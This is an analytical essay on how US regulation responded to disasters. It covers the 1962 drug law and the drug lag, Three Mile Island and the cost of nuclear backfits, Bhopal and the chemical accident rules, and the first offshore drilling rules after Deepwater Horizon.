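Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States (0.232 / 0.039) and 2.8 in Britain (0.408 / 0.144). If the British decline reflects every cause except the American law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1 (5.9 / 2.8), so it roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. Regressions on the same data gave factors between 1.8 and 2.3. These estimates may be too low, because British firms that hoped to sell in the United States also had to meet the American rules. In the early 1970s, when Britain introduced its own efficacy rule, British productivity fell faster than American.

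This comparison is much better evidence than a forecast from 1950s demand, although its baseline is only two years, 1960 and 1961. If those years happened to be unusually good for American laboratories, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the law. It also implies a much smaller effect than Peltzman claimed. Grabowski and colleagues attribute somewhat more than a third of the rise in the cost of a new drug to regulation and the rest to causes that Britain shared.

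### The drug lag

Critics of the FDA called the late arrival of new medicines in the United States the "drug lag". Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, studied drugs discovered in American laboratories and launched in Britain. Of the 57 launched there in 1960–62, only six reached American patients later than British ones or not at all. Of the 28 launched in 1972–74, 18 did. A lack of research leads cannot explain the increase, since the drugs had already been discovered. Regulation's *Rx* (1979) compared new drugs in the two countries across nine fields of medicine from 1962 to early 1979 and found that three to four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States.

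The burden also fell more heavily on small firms. The number of firms launching at least one new chemical entity fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. The four largest firms' share of new-drug sales doubled to 49 percent, while their share of all drug sales hardly changed. Large companies could better afford the trials, and could test and sell abroad while they waited for approval, so they probably had less reason than small ones to want the law repealed.

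Gieringer tried to estimate how many deaths result from delays in drug approval. He first estimated how much of the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 came from new drugs, mainly those for high blood pressure and infections. He then assumed that approving every drug a year later would postpone all of those gains by a year, and calculated that this would cause 37,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade. For comparison, he listed three drug disasters of the 1960s in countries with looser rules, involving thalidomide, an asthma inhaler and a diarrhea medicine. He thought any of them could have killed or disabled as many as 10,000 Americans.

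Even if the FDA deserved credit for preventing all three, and a disabling injury counted the same as a death, the benefit would offset the harm from only about five to ten months of delay. Estimates of the actual delay often ran to two years or more. But Gieringer's figures for lives saved by drugs are partly guesswork based on talks with medical experts. He also assumes that doctors adopt a drug as soon as they can, though he concedes that blood pressure drugs were underused for years after approval. His numbers make it plausible that the delays killed more people than they saved, but they are too rough to prove it.

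Deaths from a harmful drug are politically very different from deaths caused by waiting for a useful one, because the families of people poisoned by a drug know what happened, while people who die waiting for one may never have heard of it. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) describes those who die waiting as lying in an "invisible graveyard".

### Faster approval

Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, and the FDA set up a fast track for important drugs. By the mid-1980s, the fast track had cut their approval times by as much as 40 percent, to an average of 19 months. The arthritis drug Oraflex was approved through the fast track and left the market in 1982 after killing 11 people in the United States and about 60 in Britain. Critics demanded stricter rules, but the FDA kept looking for ways to speed up approvals.

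In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug makers for reviews in exchange for deadlines. The agency had to approve or reject 90 percent of priority applications within six months and 90 percent of the others within a year, later ten months. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, estimate that the faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion and cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion in lost safety. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit slightly exceeds the highest estimate of the cost.

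The FDA also introduced accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs against serious diseases. A firm can sell such a drug based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, but must then run a trial to confirm that benefit. The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 wrote several of the agency's faster procedures into law, according to Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024). Some firms were slow to finish their confirming trials, and in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

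Fading memory explains this history poorly. Officials evidently still remembered thalidomide in 1998, when the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy under strict conditions. Doctors and patients had to register, and women had to take monthly pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception. Reformers also had research to cite. Mulligan finds that the president's economic reports of 1975, 1987 and 1989 cited Peltzman's study, the first only 13 years after the law passed.

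Evidence against delay was not always enough to change policy, though, and it seems to have worked most easily when established drug makers also wanted faster approval. Mulligan suggests that the 1992 fees worked because manufacturers, patients and the FDA all gained from them. Faster approval of generic drugs, however, helps patients at the expense of companies whose patents have expired. Congress passed a similar fee law for generics in 2012, yet the median wait for approval rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015.

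The latest changes depart further from the 1962 rules. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for some drugs, and that June it launched a voucher scheme meant to cut selected reviews to one or two months. Early in 2026 its leaders said that one main trial with supporting evidence, rather than two main trials, would be the normal standard for approval. The pandemic had given reformers a powerful new example of the cost of delay. In a summary of Mulligan's work, the Becker Friedman Institute puts the cost to the United States of a half-year delay in COVID-19 vaccines at about a trillion dollars. Those vaccines had been through very large trials, however, so their success supports quick reviews but provides little evidence about whether one trial is enough for an ordinary drug.

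## Three Mile Island and the cost of nuclear safety rules

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted. Very little radiation escaped, and later studies found no detectable effect on anyone's health. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, nevertheless imposed costly new requirements on plants across the country, and American utilities ordered no new reactor for more than 25 years. Many in the industry blame the rules for the lack of orders, but critics of that view say reactors were becoming unaffordable well before the accident.

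### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, at about 4 a.m. The reactor shut down automatically, but pressure rose in its cooling system and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out as steam while the control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed.

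No instrument showed whether water still covered the core. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which looked high enough. To keep the emergency pumps from overfilling that tank, they cut back the flow. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water level around the core dropped and the fuel overheated.

The Three Mile Island accident harmed the plant's owner far more than the public. The 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, put the cost of cleanup, liability and litigation at more than $4 billion.

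A commission appointed by President Carter and led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, reported after six months that the NRC was preoccupied with equipment safety and had neglected the people running the equipment. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how little the agency required of operators. They needed a high school education and two years of experience in power plants, only one of which had to be at a nuclear plant, and could pass the licensing exam with 70 percent. Their training covered routine work and minor malfunctions but not major accidents. The commission concluded that preventing another serious accident would take fundamental changes in the NRC's organization, practices and, above all, attitudes.

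### What the NRC and the industry changed

Within a year the NRC had an action plan that followed the commission's diagnosis fairly closely. It required better operator training, redesigned control rooms, changes to cooling systems and more detailed reports of abnormal events. Inspectors began making surprise visits. The NRC also became much more willing to punish violations. Rust and Rothwell report about one fine for every ten plants in 1979, one for every two in 1980, and one per plant by 1989.

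Plants also had to notify the NRC immediately of significant events, and they now rehearse their emergency response several times a year, with state and local agencies joining some of the drills. Their role in emergency planning gave local governments a new way to obstruct a plant. On Long Island, the county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the newly built Shoreham reactor, which never entered commercial service.

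The utilities made one of the largest changes themselves, without a legal mandate. In 1979 they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), their own inspectorate, which evaluates plants, accredits training programs and circulates lessons from mishaps. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every utility running or building a reactor had joined by the end of 1980. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees. The number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. The utilities had a selfish reason to police one another, because outsiders judge the industry by its worst member, according to people in the industry cited in *Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on New Nuclear* (Vondracek, 2020).

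Most of these measures addressed the accident's cause. Better instruments and better-trained operators would have made a repeat of the accident much less likely. The NRC also lists fire protection among the upgrades that followed, though fire did not start the accident. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant had exposed weak fire protection in 1975.

Some reform was under way before the accident, which fits the weak form of the claim. Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the NRC started its program of stationing inspectors at plants in 1977. According to Touran (2020), the number of NRC guides and positions rose from 4 in 1970 to 304 in 1978. The neglect of operators is harder to fit into this account of earlier reform, because the agency had written hundreds of documents about reactors but done little about the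 people in the control room.

### How a backfit raises the cost of a plant

A backfit is a new safety requirement applied to a plant already built or licensed. On a half-built plant, the new equipment may be a small part of the expense, because engineers also have to redo drawings and safety analyses, and crews may have to tear out pipes or cables they have just installed. Nuclear quality rules require documentation for every weld and component, so each alteration adds documents to check. Meanwhile, the utility owes interest on everything it has spent and has no electricity from the plant to sell.

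Suppose a utility has spent $2 billion when the NRC orders a change that costs $50 million and delays the plant by two years. At 10 percent interest, the utility's investment grows to $2 billion × 1.1², or $2.42 billion. The delay therefore costs $420 million, more than eight times the price of the change. At 20 percent interest, it would cost $880 million.

Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* notes that American interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. This makes it hard to say what the backfit cost. The new requirement caused the delay, but the same delay would have cost half as much at ordinary interest rates. An analyst could therefore attribute the full $880 million to the NRC, or much of it to the state of the economy, without making an arithmetical mistake.

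Utilities had also made themselves vulnerable. Koomey reports that many began construction with as little as 10 percent of the design finished. A builder who starts that early will redo much of the work whatever the regulator does, and any new rules come while the plans are still changing.

### Plants already running

Rust and Rothwell treated the accident as a natural experiment because it changed regulation suddenly. They used monthly records from 116 reactors and compared the years before the accident with 1984 to 1993, leaving out the transition, when most of the retrofitting took place. In their model, an operator decides each month whether to run the reactor, shut it for maintenance or refueling, or close it permanently. They then inferred the profits that would have made operators' actual decisions sensible.

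On this estimate, the new regime eliminated over 90 percent of the profits owners could expect from continuing to run their plants. Closing the plants still made no sense, because the construction money was already spent and dismantling a reactor is expensive. Extra inspections had made each refueling about 500 hours longer, which would cost the owner of a large reactor roughly $20 million a year in replacement power if it was refueled annually. So operators began refueling every 18 months instead of every 12.

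The 90 percent figure is much more informative about the owners' losses than about the total cost of complying with safety rules. It comes from a model of behavior, not from company accounts, and it covers whatever changed between the two periods, including falling fossil fuel prices. It also combines the effects of safety rules and price regulation. State commissions, which set electricity prices, became less willing to let utilities pass their costs on to customers. During the 1980s they disallowed about $14 billion of nuclear costs, compared with $0.7 billion for other plants. Disallowing a cost shifts it from customers to shareholders without increasing the total cost to society.

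Direct estimates of that cost are poor. Vondracek cites a 1982 figure of $14 million per reactor for backfits and retrofits from the General Accounting Office, a congressional watchdog, and derives an industry total of about $5 billion. The two figures don't match, because $5 billion would cover more than 350 reactors at $14 million each, and the country had about 70 in operation.

### Plants under construction

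The most striking evidence against the rules comes from reactors that were unfinished in 1979. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes a study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of 349 reactors in seven countries. The study uses "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant were built in one night. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time of the accident, according to the institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. The costs of these plants rose steeply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that some took 13 to 17 years to build and cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. French costs rose more modestly.

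In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke draws on the same study and writes that the median cost of reactors under construction at the time of the accident was 2.8 times that of earlier plants. He attributes the difference to physical rework, and thinks backfitting raised costs more than any other regulatory tool of the period.

But costs were already rising before the accident. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports that construction costs rose by 190 percent across the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onward and finished before the accident. Most of the plants still unfinished in 1979 had started later, so the existing trend would have made them more expensive anyway. The 2.8 figure therefore overstates the accident's effect. Touran attributes only 12 percent of retrofit costs to the accident, 50 percent to other regulation and 38 percent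 to improvements the utilities chose to make.

Despite the new rules, the builders of St. Lucie 2, a Florida reactor from the same period, finished it in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt.

France provides the closest thing to a control group, as Britain did for the 1962 drug law. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that the French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labor and pre-operating costs. It adds that overnight costs exclude the cost of delay, and that of the seven countries only South Korea saw falling costs in the modern era, according to unaudited figures from its own nuclear utility. These are good reasons to doubt that nuclear power gets cheaper with practice, but they do less to explain away the near tripling of American costs. Adding €10 billion raises the French total by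 only 14 percent, and including interest would make the late American plants look worse.

Cooper (2012), in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, tried to separate the causes statistically, using data on 251 planned or completed American reactors. Stricter safety regulation was associated with longer construction and higher costs, even after he controlled for interest rates, plant size and how busy the industry was. Once he accounted for the strictness of the rules, the period after the accident had no significant separate effect on cost. These results show that safety rules were expensive, but not how many of them the accident caused, since regulation tightened both before and after 1979.

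Unlike the overruns, the end of new orders is hard to blame on the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) find in *Three Mile Island* that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Cooper finds that by 1978 utilities had cancelled more capacity than they had completed. They later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil shock, when growth slowed to around 3 percent. Utilities like to keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Few of them would have been ordering reactors in 1980 even without the accident.

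### Whether the plants became safer

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to provide much data, so researchers mostly study smaller events. One of the most useful is the unplanned "scram", an emergency shutdown in which control rods drop into the core. Each scram strains equipment and gives machinery and operators another chance to fail. Unplanned automatic scrams at the average plant fell from 7.4 in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990.

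David and colleagues studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants that opened before 1976. The table shows how long the plants ran on average before any shutdown, and what share of all shutdowns began with a machine failure or operator error.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run before a shutdown (days) | 26.1 | 32.9 | 53.3 |
| Shutdowns due to equipment failure | 59.3% | 51.5% | 47.2% |
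| Shutdowns due to operator error | 9.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |

After adjusting for the timing of repairs and refueling, David and colleagues found that most of the fall in risk came after 1985 and at the plants with the worst earlier records. Most other plants showed no significant improvement. Perhaps training and INPO's evaluations took years to work and helped badly run plants most. Some of the worst plants may also have been unlucky in the late 1970s, in which case their records would have improved anyway. Rust and Rothwell add that better technology and ordinary experience reduced shutdowns too, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the rules. Operator error did fall, however, as one would expect if the Kemeny Commission's remedies worked.

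From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. The sales tested whether owners would neglect safety to make money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these plants with those still under price regulation and found that safety improved after the sales. A shutdown is very expensive for a company that depends on selling power, so it has a reason to maintain its plant well. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects problems in the data and methods of this line of research and finds a much smaller effect, which becomes insignificant if 2008 and 2009 are left out. Under either estimate, the sales don't seem to have made the plants less safe.

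This is weak evidence for relaxing the 1979 rules. Both groups of plants operated under them, and Hausman stresses that the profit motive works only because a strong regulator can shut an unsafe plant. The data also don't directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

### Limiting the cost, 1985 to 2026

In 1985 the NRC restricted its own power to order backfits. Its staff now had to show that a change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justified the cost. Changes needed for "adequate protection" of the public were exempt. A federal court struck the rule down in 1987 because its wording might have let the NRC consider cost even when deciding what protection was adequate, and the agency issued a corrected version the next year. The exemption leaves the NRC considerable discretion, which mattered again when it wrote new rules after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

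The backfit rule came too late for most plants affected by Three Mile Island. Spending on major additions to operating reactors had already peaked in 1984. In 1992 Congress tried to help future builders by creating a combined license to build and operate a reactor, so that a utility would no longer finish a plant and then fail to get permission to run it.

The two reactors built at Vogtle in Georgia under that system still cost about $35 billion. Pielke notes that construction again began with an incomplete design, that most of the workers had never built a reactor, and that 40 to 80 percent of components failed their tests at various points. Strict quality rules made each failure more expensive to fix, but limits on backfitting would not have prevented them.

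The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced some NRC fees and required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, directed the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards, and called for a reorganization that could include staff cuts. It also ordered stricter limits on design changes once construction has begun. The NRC was to propose a wholesale revision of its rules by February 2026 and finish it by that November. Pielke points out that Congress has not written the limits on design changes into law, so a later administration could undo them.

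Supporters of these changes argue that delay also harms people, as critics of the FDA did about the drug lag. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They blame the accident for halting the growth of the American fleet, but utilities were already cancelling reactors in the 1970s, so safety rules can explain only part of that toll. The financial cost of delay is easier to trace. Pielke calculates that each extra year of review adds about $700 million to the cost of a $10 billion project financed at 7 percent.

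Opponents can reply that reactor owners don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe. Federal law caps their liability, and the industry's insurance pool holds about $15.5 billion, while Cooper cites estimates of up to $250 billion for Fukushima. John Ahearne, who became the NRC's acting chairman after Three Mile Island, believed the accident had finally broken the agency's ties to the promotion of nuclear power, but a mission that includes not getting in the industry's way restores some of those ties.

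A rough break-even calculation shows why the dispute persists. In 1986 the NRC put the chance of a severe accident at an American plant at 12 percent over 20 years, or about 0.64 percent a year. If the rules adopted after 1979 had halved the risk, it would have been 1.28 percent without them. With a loss of $250 billion per accident, the rules would be worth 0.5 × 0.0128 × $250 billion, or $1.6 billion a year. That is $16 million for each of about 100 reactors, roughly what the longer refueling outages alone cost a large plant. If the loss were $1 trillion, which Cooper considers possible near New York or Los Angeles, the benefit would be $64 million per reactor. But the halving of the risk is a guess, and many severe accidents would cost far less than Fukushima, as Three Mile Island did.

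The individual measures are easier to judge than the whole package. Rebuilding half-finished plants was probably the most wasteful part of the response, and a firm limit on design changes during construction would remove much of that expense. Operator training and regular inspection cost less and are more likely to have produced the safety gains of the late 1980s. An NRC with fixed deadlines and fewer staff might have more trouble keeping up the inspections.

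## Bhopal and the delayed chemical safety rules

On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that made the same chemical in West Virginia. The NRC had an action plan within a year of Three Mile Island, but after Bhopal, Congress took almost two years to require American firms to disclose the hazardous chemicals they handled. Federal agencies took more than eleven years to finish the rules meant to prevent a similar release.

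### The leak and the cuts before it

*The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that about a ton of water entered a storage tank and set off a reaction, building up heat and pressure until a safety valve gave way. Three systems might have limited the release, but none was working. The plant had drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit to use elsewhere. Three weeks earlier, staff had switched off the scrubber, which neutralizes escaping gas. The flare, which burns gas off, had been out of service for three months.

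The official count of immediate deaths was 2,259, while Broughton puts immediate deaths at 3,800. He also cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Learning from the past to plan for the future* gives more than 25,000 deaths by 1994. The gas reached about half a million people, and researchers could not track the many who left the city for good. Even the lowest figure is more than 20 times the death toll of Elixir Sulfanilamide.

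The plant had been losing money. Indebted farmers were buying less pesticide, and by 1984 the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. In July its managers were told to close it and prepare it for sale. When no buyer appeared, the company planned to ship the main units to another country but meanwhile kept the plant running. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* lists cuts in staffing, pay, training and the maintenance of safeguards, including the refrigeration.

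The flare and the scrubber both went out of service after the July order, which supports the view that cost cutting contributed to the disaster. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, a theory that Broughton says numerous independent sources have challenged. Even if a saboteur let the water in, the company would still have to explain why all three safeguards were idle. Local officials knew of safety problems but were reluctant to burden a struggling employer.

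Union Carbide eventually settled for $470 million, and its shares rose 7 percent on the news. Families of the dead received $2,200 on average. A company that expected to pay so little for a disaster had a weak financial reason to maintain expensive safeguards.

### How the Institute release brought the danger home

After Bhopal, Union Carbide shut down methyl isocyanate production at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, for several months and installed $5 million worth of safety equipment, according to the National Academies. Representative Henry Waxman then released an internal company memo from September 1984. The memo warned of a runaway reaction that could cause a "catastrophic failure" of the storage tanks at Institute, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*. The company denied that the plant endangered its neighbors.

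On August 11, 1985, the Institute plant released a cloud containing another pesticide ingredient, aldicarb oxime. About 135 people went to the hospital, and nobody died. Coppock, in *Communicating Corporate Disaster*, considers the release far less hazardous than the one at Bhopal. But it came while public attention was still on Bhopal and only months after the company's assurances. The near miss showed Americans that an accident could happen at a plant run by the parent company itself.

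The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had already inspected American producers and users of methyl isocyanate because of Bhopal. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) explains that OSHA's standards dealt mainly with routine exposure and did not cover the precautions needed to prevent large releases. After the Institute accident, OSHA began a program of special inspections and concluded from them that inspectors had to examine a plant's management as well as its equipment.

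Congress acted on disclosure first. On December 10, 1985, the House voted 212 to 211 to make firms report significant emissions of extremely hazardous chemicals, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Superfund*. With a one-vote margin, the amendment would probably have failed without Bhopal and Institute, though any other influence on a single member could have been just as decisive. Congress could also add the amendment to a bill it was already considering, the renewal of the Superfund law it had passed after Love Canal, much as it already had a drug bill pending in 1937.

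The table shows the four main American measures that followed.

| Measure | Date | Time after Bhopal | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | October 1986 | 1 year 10 months | Firms must report the hazardous chemicals they store, use and release, and states and communities must plan for accidents. |
| Clean Air Act Amendments | November 1990 | 5 years 11 months | OSHA and the EPA must write rules to prevent chemical accidents. |
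| OSHA process safety standard | February 1992 | 7 years 2 months | Employers must analyze the hazards of each covered process and manage them through training, maintenance and written procedures. |
| EPA risk management rule | June 1996 | 11 years 6 months | Plants must run an accident prevention program and file a plan that includes a worst-case release. |

### Why prevention took longer

A disclosure law mostly requires paperwork, while a prevention rule can force a firm to rebuild part of a plant. A later version of the risk management rule contained both kinds of duty, which allows a rough comparison of their costs. EPA estimates in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that firms spend $12.7 million a year on giving the public information and $168.7 million on adopting safer technology. The disclosure requirement had passed the House by only one vote, even though disclosure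 is the cheaper duty.

OSHA did not publish a draft of its standard until July 1990. By then serious accidents had also occurred in the United States, including an explosion at a Phillips chemical plant in Texas that killed 24 people in October 1989. These accidents may have influenced the prevention rules as much as Bhopal did. OSHA's draft came four months before Congress ordered the agency to write a standard, and industry groups and three states had already produced rules or guidance. This early work looks like the weak form of the claim, but much of it began after Bhopal, so it is little evidence of what would have happened without any disaster. Europe had acted earlier, after its own accidents at Flixborough and Seveso in the 1970s.

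The American rules addressed the cause of the Bhopal disaster fairly well, though they did not apply to plants in India. The 1990 law directed OSHA to require maintenance of critical equipment and written procedures for managing changes to a plant. A firm that followed these rules would have had to review a decision to drain a refrigeration unit.

OSHA estimated that complying with the final rule would cost $888.7 million a year for the first five years and $405.8 million a year for the next five. Its 1990 estimate had been $637.7 million a year, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules*. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 132 deaths a year at first and 264 later. It also expected firms to save $719.9 million a year, rising to $1.44 billion, through higher productivity, less damage and fewer stoppages. If firms passed on the whole cost, their prices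 would rise by no more than 0.07 percent on average.

The forecast savings are somewhat doubtful, because firms that could save so much should have adopted the measures without a mandate, yet OSHA found no industry in full compliance. Without those savings, the rule costs an average of $647 million a year over the decade, or roughly $1.1 billion in 2014 money. If a life is valued at $9 million and injuries are ignored, the rule must prevent about 120 deaths a year to break even. That is more than a third of the 330 annual deaths that OSHA attributed to major accidents with hazardous materials. The four American disasters that OSHA names between October 1989 and May 1991 killed only 51 people, so either smaller accidents accounted for most of the 330 or the estimate was too high.

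The EPA was even slower than that, and had only just published a draft by November 1993, when Congress had told it to issue its final rule. The EPA later concluded that the draft would have severely harmed small businesses. The draft would also have required documents of 1,000 pages or more from large, complex plants. After receiving about 770 written comments, the agency proposed a lighter version in 1995, with fewer duties for less dangerous plants, and finished the rule in June 1996. Plants then had three years to comply, so the last duties took effect more than 14 years after Bhopal.

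The revisions made the rule considerably cheaper. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), a review by the GAO, a congressional watchdog, reports that the EPA estimated costs of $144 million in the first year and $75 million a year from the fourth, against benefits of $62 million and $174 million. But the EPA's strictest accident-prevention requirements were nearly identical to OSHA's, so many plants had probably already paid much of the cost of complying.

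### India's response

India's first law after the disaster, passed in March 1985, made the government the sole legal representative of the victims. Parliament passed a broad Environment Protection Act the next year. *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* lists further measures, including an amended Factories Act in 1987, compulsory environmental assessments of large projects in 1994 and rules on emergency planning for chemical accidents in 1996. India and the United States were both still adding accident rules 12 years after Bhopal.

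Broughton thinks economic growth usually took precedence over these laws. He reports that India removed bans on industry in ecologically sensitive areas as it sought foreign investment. Small factories discharged untreated wastewater into rivers. In 2001, residents of a southern town found mercury waste from a Unilever subsidiary's thermometer factory in a scrapyard near a school. Most of his evidence concerns pollution, so it does not directly show whether India enforced its chemical accident rules, but it suggests that officials still faced the choice between safety and jobs that had made them reluctant to act in Bhopal.

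Public resistance sometimes restrained companies more than the law did. DuPont negotiated a clause that would have freed it from all liability for an accident at a planned nylon plant in Goa, but residents protested for nearly a decade and the company gave up the site.

### The risk management rule since 2017

In the United States the basic duties of 1996 remain in force, but since 2017 each administration has rewritten the previous one's additions. In August 2013, less than four months after a fertilizer explosion killed 15 people in West, Texas, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety. The review led the EPA to publish stricter requirements in January 2017, a week before Obama left office, including independent audits after accidents, studies of safer technology and more information for the public. According to the EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention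 Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency paused key provisions, and most never took effect. In 2019 the first Trump administration repealed most of the new prevention duties.

The Biden administration restored many of them in March 2024, this time because of an executive order on climate change and environmental justice rather than a new disaster. A year later, the EPA announced it was reconsidering the 2024 rule. In February 2026, it proposed a rule that the law firm Holland & Knight calls a "near-complete reversal" in *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*. The Office of Management and Budget's 2026 regulatory agenda still lists the reversal as a proposed rule.

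The EPA estimates that the reversal would save firms between $235 million and $242 million a year. The original rule's $75 million cost is about $140 million at 2022 prices, so the 2024 additions cost more than the rule they amended, which may help explain why they have been much more vulnerable to reversal. Firms had also spent years building their safety programs around the 1996 duties, while in 2026 the EPA was still asking whether they had spent anything on the new ones. Repeated changes give firms a reason to wait before spending, since the next administration may cancel the requirement. The EPA expects firms to spend $13.4 million just learning what the latest version requires.

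Supporters of the rollback say the 2024 rule duplicates OSHA's standard and that publishing details of chemical plants creates security risks. The EPA also argues that no specific data show that some of the requirements reduce accidents. The lack of data is weak evidence against the requirements, because most of the 2017 provisions never took effect and so could not have produced any. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that releases that injured or killed people increased by nearly 50 percent in recent years. The increase makes it harder to argue that the existing rules are enough, though it doesn't show that the 2024 requirements would work.

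### Attempts to close the Chemical Safety Board

The 1990 amendments also created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot issue rules or fines. It did not begin work until 1998. President Trump's first administration repeatedly asked Congress to close the board, but Congress kept funding it. His second administration has again tried to close it.

On May 26, 2026, a chemical storage tank failed in Longview, Washington. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, points out that the Trump administration had already tried to close the board. The attempt cannot have caused the deaths, since the board was still operating and investigates accidents only after they happen. Closing it would mainly remove a source of evidence about which safety measures work, and the EPA says it lacks such evidence.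 Ludwig also cites a poll in which 82 percent of Trump supporters wanted stronger federal protection from toxic pollution. In early June, Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* reported that the administration still wanted to close the board.

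## Deepwater Horizon and the offshore drilling rules

On April 20, 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The Interior Department, which leases the seabed to oil companies and regulates their drilling, issued its first new safety rules within six months and finished the most detailed one in April 2016. Every administration since has tried to rewrite the 2016 rule. Congress did much less and kept a limit on what oil companies owe for damage from their spills.

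### How the barriers failed

The rig belonged to Transocean and was drilling the Macondo well for BP in about 5,000 feet of water. That day the crew was preparing to plug the well so that BP could produce oil from it later. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out of the well. To check the cement, the crew ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything flows in. The readings were abnormal, but the people in charge decided the well had passed. The crew then began replacing the heavy drilling fluid with seawater, which was too light to hold back the oil and gas.

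The cement had failed. *Trump Administration Pulls Punches in Drilling Safety Rollback*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, notes that people on the rig did not recognize the danger until it was too late. The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the sea floor. Its steel blades, called blind shear rams, should have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well. But the pipe had buckled and moved off center, so the blades could not cut it cleanly, and the well stayed open.

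### The moratorium and the first rules

Interior halted deepwater drilling at the end of May 2010. A federal judge blocked the moratorium in June, so the department issued a revised one on July 12 and lifted it on October 12. The drilling safety rule took effect two days later. The agency responsible was the Minerals Management Service, which Interior had renamed the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE).

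BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) followed the preliminary evidence closely. Firms had to install two mechanical barriers in the final section of a well in addition to the cement, run negative pressure tests, and get an official's approval before replacing heavy drilling fluid. An independent engineer had to verify that the shear rams could cut any drill pipe in the hole, and crews had to test whether a remotely operated vehicle could close the blowout preventer. These measures would have made a repeat of the accident less likely, although rams that can cut a centered pipe may still fail to cut one that has moved off center.

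OSHA took more than seven years after Bhopal to finish its chemical safety standard. BOEMRE was much faster, partly because a 1953 law already let the Interior Department regulate offshore drilling and partly because the agency skipped the usual public comment. The moratorium probably helped too. BOEMRE believed the new practices were necessary before it could permit more drilling, so oil companies had a reason to want the rule finished.

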